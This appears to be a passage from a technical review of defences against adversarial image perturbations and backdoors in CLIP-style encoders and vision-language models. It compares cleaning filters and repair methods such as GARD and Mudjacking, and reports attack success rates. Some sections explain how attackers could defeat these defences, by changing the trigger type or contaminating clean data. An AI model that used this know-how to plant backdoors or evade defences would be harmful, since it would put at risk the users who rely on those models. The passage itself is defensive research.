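JPEG compression discards fine detail. Reducing the colour depth to 4 bits rounds each value to one of 16 levels, which are 17/255 apart. This erases some of an attacker's changes, such as one from 95/255 to 105/255, because both values round to 102/255. It slightly enlarges others, such as one from 100/255 to 116/255, which becomes a change from 102/255 to 119/255. A median filter replaces each value with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it, and total-variation minimisation produces a smoother image close to the original.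 ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks that rebuild the image.

Jia and colleagues tested all six on the commercial models from their main experiment, with 100 image pairs. The table gives average attack success:

| Cleaning method | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| 4-bit colour | 77.8% | 60.5% | 50.8% |
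| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

IAU-FOA still succeeded more than half the time against the strongest cleaner. The median filter, which needs very little computation, did nearly as well as DISCO. IAU-FOA also lost a smaller share of its success than the other attacks, perhaps because its search already varies brightness and colour. These 100 pairs were easier than the full set of 1,000, so the drop from one row to the next is more informative than the exact rates.

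Cleaning can also damage normal images. Xu and Tang measured this side effect for three defences that work while the model is in use. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. TPAP adds a counter-perturbation. IG-Defense changes the activity of important neurons instead of altering the image.

| Data and defence | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on attacked images, before and after |
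|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 93.9%, 87.5% | 98.5%, 48.8% | 1.1%, 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, IG-Defense | 93.0%, 85.5% | 97.9%, 23.1% | 1.2%, 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TPAP | 93.0%, 79.5% | 97.9%, 49.0% | 1.2%, 23.2% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 71.1%, 64.8% | 79.1%, 18.7% | 5.8%, 27.4% |
| ImageNet, IG-Defense | 76.2%, 52.3% | 83.4%, 11.2% | 5.1%, 31.3% |
| ImageNet, TPAP | 69.8%, 32.4% | 70.6%, 0.6% | 7.5%, 5.2% |

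On ImageNet, TPAP almost always prevented the attacker's chosen label, but it replaced that label with other wrong ones. It more than halved accuracy on clean images and slightly reduced accuracy on attacked images. DiffPure was the least damaging of the three defences, but it recovered the right label for only about a quarter of the attacked images.

Xu and Tang also tried to detect altered images by checking whether small changes, such as blurring, moved an image's embedding unusually far, but the results for altered and clean images overlapped too much to tell them apart. Hiding the exact label names from the attacker, for example by giving "truck" as "heavy-duty lorry", lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5 points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant labels to the published list sometimes helped the attacker.

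### Larger models and longer reasoning

A larger language model gives little protection against these perturbations. In Jia and colleagues' tests on 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA succeeded 82.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 82.3% on the version with 72 billion, while the older M-Attack succeeded 56.9% and 57.1% of the time. Whatever its size, the language model depends on the image encoder for its information about the picture. However, sticky notes affected the largest LLaVA model less than the smaller ones.

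OpenAI reported in January 2025 that giving its o1-preview and o1-mini models more time to reason made many attacks less successful, with some exceptions. Extra reasoning does not protect against the strongest image attacks, since M-Attack-V2 succeeded almost every time on GPT-5 at every level of reasoning effort.

Nor did size protect models against backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues or by Carlini and Terzis.

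### Keeping poisoned data out

The most direct defence against poisoning is to remove the poisoned examples. One method, SAFE-CLIP, sorts image-caption pairs into probably safe and risky ones during training. It matches images to captions only for the safe pairs, and admits more pairs as training goes on. Only whoever trains the model can do this.

Filters can fail badly when poisoned examples lack the feature the filter screens for. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for examples with an unusual training loss and trains the model to unlearn them. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested it on seven CIFAR-10 backdoors. It cut the trigger's success rate to below 1% for two of them, but for four others the trigger still worked at least 88% of the time.

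### Repairing a model after training

Someone who downloads a finished model has to repair it instead. The simplest way is to continue training it on clean data, which may remove its response to the trigger. CleanCLIP also trains each encoder to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same image or text. This weakens the link between a patch and a caption, because the model has to rely on the rest of the image.

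Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, use adversarial perturbations to repair a CLIP encoder without knowing the trigger or the target. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a clean image and search for a faint perturbation, within 8/255, that moves its embedding as far as possible.
2. Search separately for a 32 × 32 patch that does the same when it covers the middle of the image.
3. Train the encoder to give both altered images the embedding of the clean image, and to keep matching clean images to their captions.
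4. Repeat with the updated encoder.

The loss for step 3 is

L_match + 0.8 · mean[1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(x))] + 0.8 · mean[1 − cos(f(P(x)), f(x))]

where f is the image encoder, P pastes the patch and L_match is CLIP's usual training loss. Training treats f(x) as fixed in the last two terms, so the altered images move towards the clean one and not the reverse.

The searches tend to find the backdoor even though they do not target any particular label. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with the target "mushroom". For BadVision, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the faint perturbation raised the average probability of "mushroom" by 31 percentage points, while the patch hardly changed it. For BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch in the corner, only the patch search had a clear effect. It raised the probability of "mushroom" by 3.4 points, more than it raised any of the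 other 999 classes, even though the patch it found was larger than the trigger and in a different place.

They then compared several repairs on six backdoors. The table shows how often the trigger still worked on one of the two CLIP models they tested:

| Backdoor and trigger | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, yellow patch | 99.9% | 44.1% | 31.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
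| Blended, pattern mixed into the image | 99.9% | 75.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| SIG, signal over the image | 99.6% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| BadEncoder, white square | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| BadCLIP, optimised patch | 99.9% | 89.6% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| BadVision, faint pattern | 99.6% | 38.1% | 18.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% |

GARD also kept the success rate below 1% for all six backdoors on the other model. On the model in the table, GARD lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, while CleanCLIP lowered it by 5 to 8. On the other model, GARD lowered it by up to 6 points. Both searches are necessary, since BadCLIP still succeeded 99.8% of the time without the patch search, and BadVision succeeded 36.6% of the time without the search for a faint perturbation.

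GARD needs a fairly large and very clean set of images. With the usual 20,000 images, BadVision's success rate fell to 0.6%, but with 1,000 it stayed at 88%. Contamination weakens the defence even more. When the 20,000 were supplemented with one BadCLIP image carrying the trigger and the attacker's label, the attack's success rate after repair rose from 0.8% to 19%. Two such images raised it to 69%, and twenty raised it to 99%. A developer could check 20,000 images by hand, but collecting them automatically from the web would be risky.

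### Patching from one reported error

Mudjacking, by Liu and colleagues, repairs an encoder after someone notices a mistake. Suppose a shop's classifier labels a picture of a monkey with a white square as "hen". The shop sends the picture to the encoder's developer, together with a picture of a monkey that the classifier labels correctly. Mudjacking covers different parts of the first picture to find which ones make its embedding differ from the second's, and treats those parts as the trigger. It then retrains the encoder so that the two pictures have similar embeddings, the trigger no longer changes the embeddings of other images, and clean images keep their original embeddings.

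On a CLIP encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor, this cut the trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 0.4%, while accuracy on everyday objects fell from 96.7% to 95.7%. Repairing the shop's classifier alone was much less effective. In a test with a smaller encoder, fine-tuning only the classifier cut the trigger's success rate to 0.4%, but just 11% of images with the trigger got the right label, because the encoder still gave them misleading embeddings. Mudjacking raised the share labelled correctly to 73%.

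Mudjacking depends on finding the trigger. When the attacker used two triggers in random places, a repair based on one reported input left the attack with a 38% success rate. A second reported input, containing the other trigger, was needed to bring it down to 2%. With a faint trigger over the whole image, 60% of attacks still worked after the repair. That rate fell to 7% when Liu and colleagues gave Mudjacking the exact trigger, so most of these failures came from the search for the trigger.

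### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence may stop existing attacks only because nobody designed them to get past it. JPEG compression, for example, protected ImageBind only until Zhang and colleagues included it in their search. A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets them adapt the attack to it. None of the cleaning tests on commercial models did this, so IAU-FOA's 58.7% under DISCO probably isn't the most an attacker could achieve.

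InverTune, a backdoor repair method from 2026, looks for a patch that reveals the attacker's target, then reconstructs the trigger and repairs the model. It failed when Wang and colleagues violated one of its assumptions by replacing BadCLIP's patch trigger with a faint pattern over the whole image. The target was still "banana", but InverTune identified it as "screen", and the trigger worked 72.6% of the time after the repair, compared with 93.8% before. When they gave InverTune the correct target, the rate fell to 3.5%. An attacker who knew how InverTune identifies the target could therefore defeat it by using a different kind of trigger.

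Wang and colleagues tested GARD against two attackers who knew about it. The first regularly applied two steps of GARD to a copy of the backdoored model and trained the backdoor to survive them. The second trained the model so that GARD's searches would find less to correct. GARD still cut the attacks' success rate to below 1% in every case. This is encouraging, but the first attacker simulated only two steps of a repair that lasts ten passes through the data, and GARD's developers designed both attacks. Both attacks also used the kinds of trigger that GARD searches for, which are faint patterns and small patches. GARD might not find a concept trigger such as wire mesh.

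### Does one defence help against the other threat?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more resistant to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors. A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint patterns and rely on features that small changes can't erase, such as a bright patch that always appears with the same label. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) argued that this difference in features described the result more clearly than a general trade-off did.

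Gao and colleagues later showed that the outcome depends on which changes the model trains against. They applied adversarial training to a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, training some models against changes to pixel values and others against spatial distortions, which move pixels around.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
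| Small patch | Pixel changes up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Small patch | Pixel changes up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Small patch | Spatial distortions | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Picture blended over the image | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Picture blended over the image | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Increasing the pixel budget up to 12/255 strengthened the patch backdoor, as Weng and colleagues had found. Only a budget large enough to ruin much of the model's accuracy removed it. Spatial distortions worked much better against the patch, probably because they break it up, but they did not work well against the blended picture. Random distortions were less effective than adversarial ones, leaving the patch working 45% of the time at about the same clean accuracy.

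The same pattern appears in CLIP. Wang and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training, with faint pixel changes, to their backdoored models. In one model, this cut the success rate of the blended and signal triggers to 0.2% or less, but the yellow patch still worked 54% of the time and BadCLIP's patch 77%. The training made the patches less effective too, but not nearly enough to make the model safe, and clean accuracy fell considerably.

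Most backdoor repairs should do nothing against perturbations. Even a perfect repair only turns a backdoored model into a clean one, and UnivIntruder, M-Attack and IAU-FOA all work on clean models. Filtering the training data has the same limit. Mudjacking can correct one reported adversarial example, but Liu and colleagues leave open what it would mean to fix all similar ones. GARD may be an exception, because the part of its loss that deals with faint perturbations is similar to FARE's. A model repaired with GARD should resist some perturbations, but Wang and colleagues tested it only against backdoors.

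Small models can be defended against both threats at once, but they lose accuracy. Gao and colleagues combined pixel changes of up to 2/255 with spatial distortions during training. Across seven CIFAR-10 backdoors, average trigger success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time. NAD, which repairs the model after training, left average trigger success at 7.8% on CIFAR-10 but kept accuracy at 88.2%. Gao and colleagues designed the combined training to stop backdoors, and its limit on pixel changes is an eighth of the 16/255 that attacks on closed models typically use.
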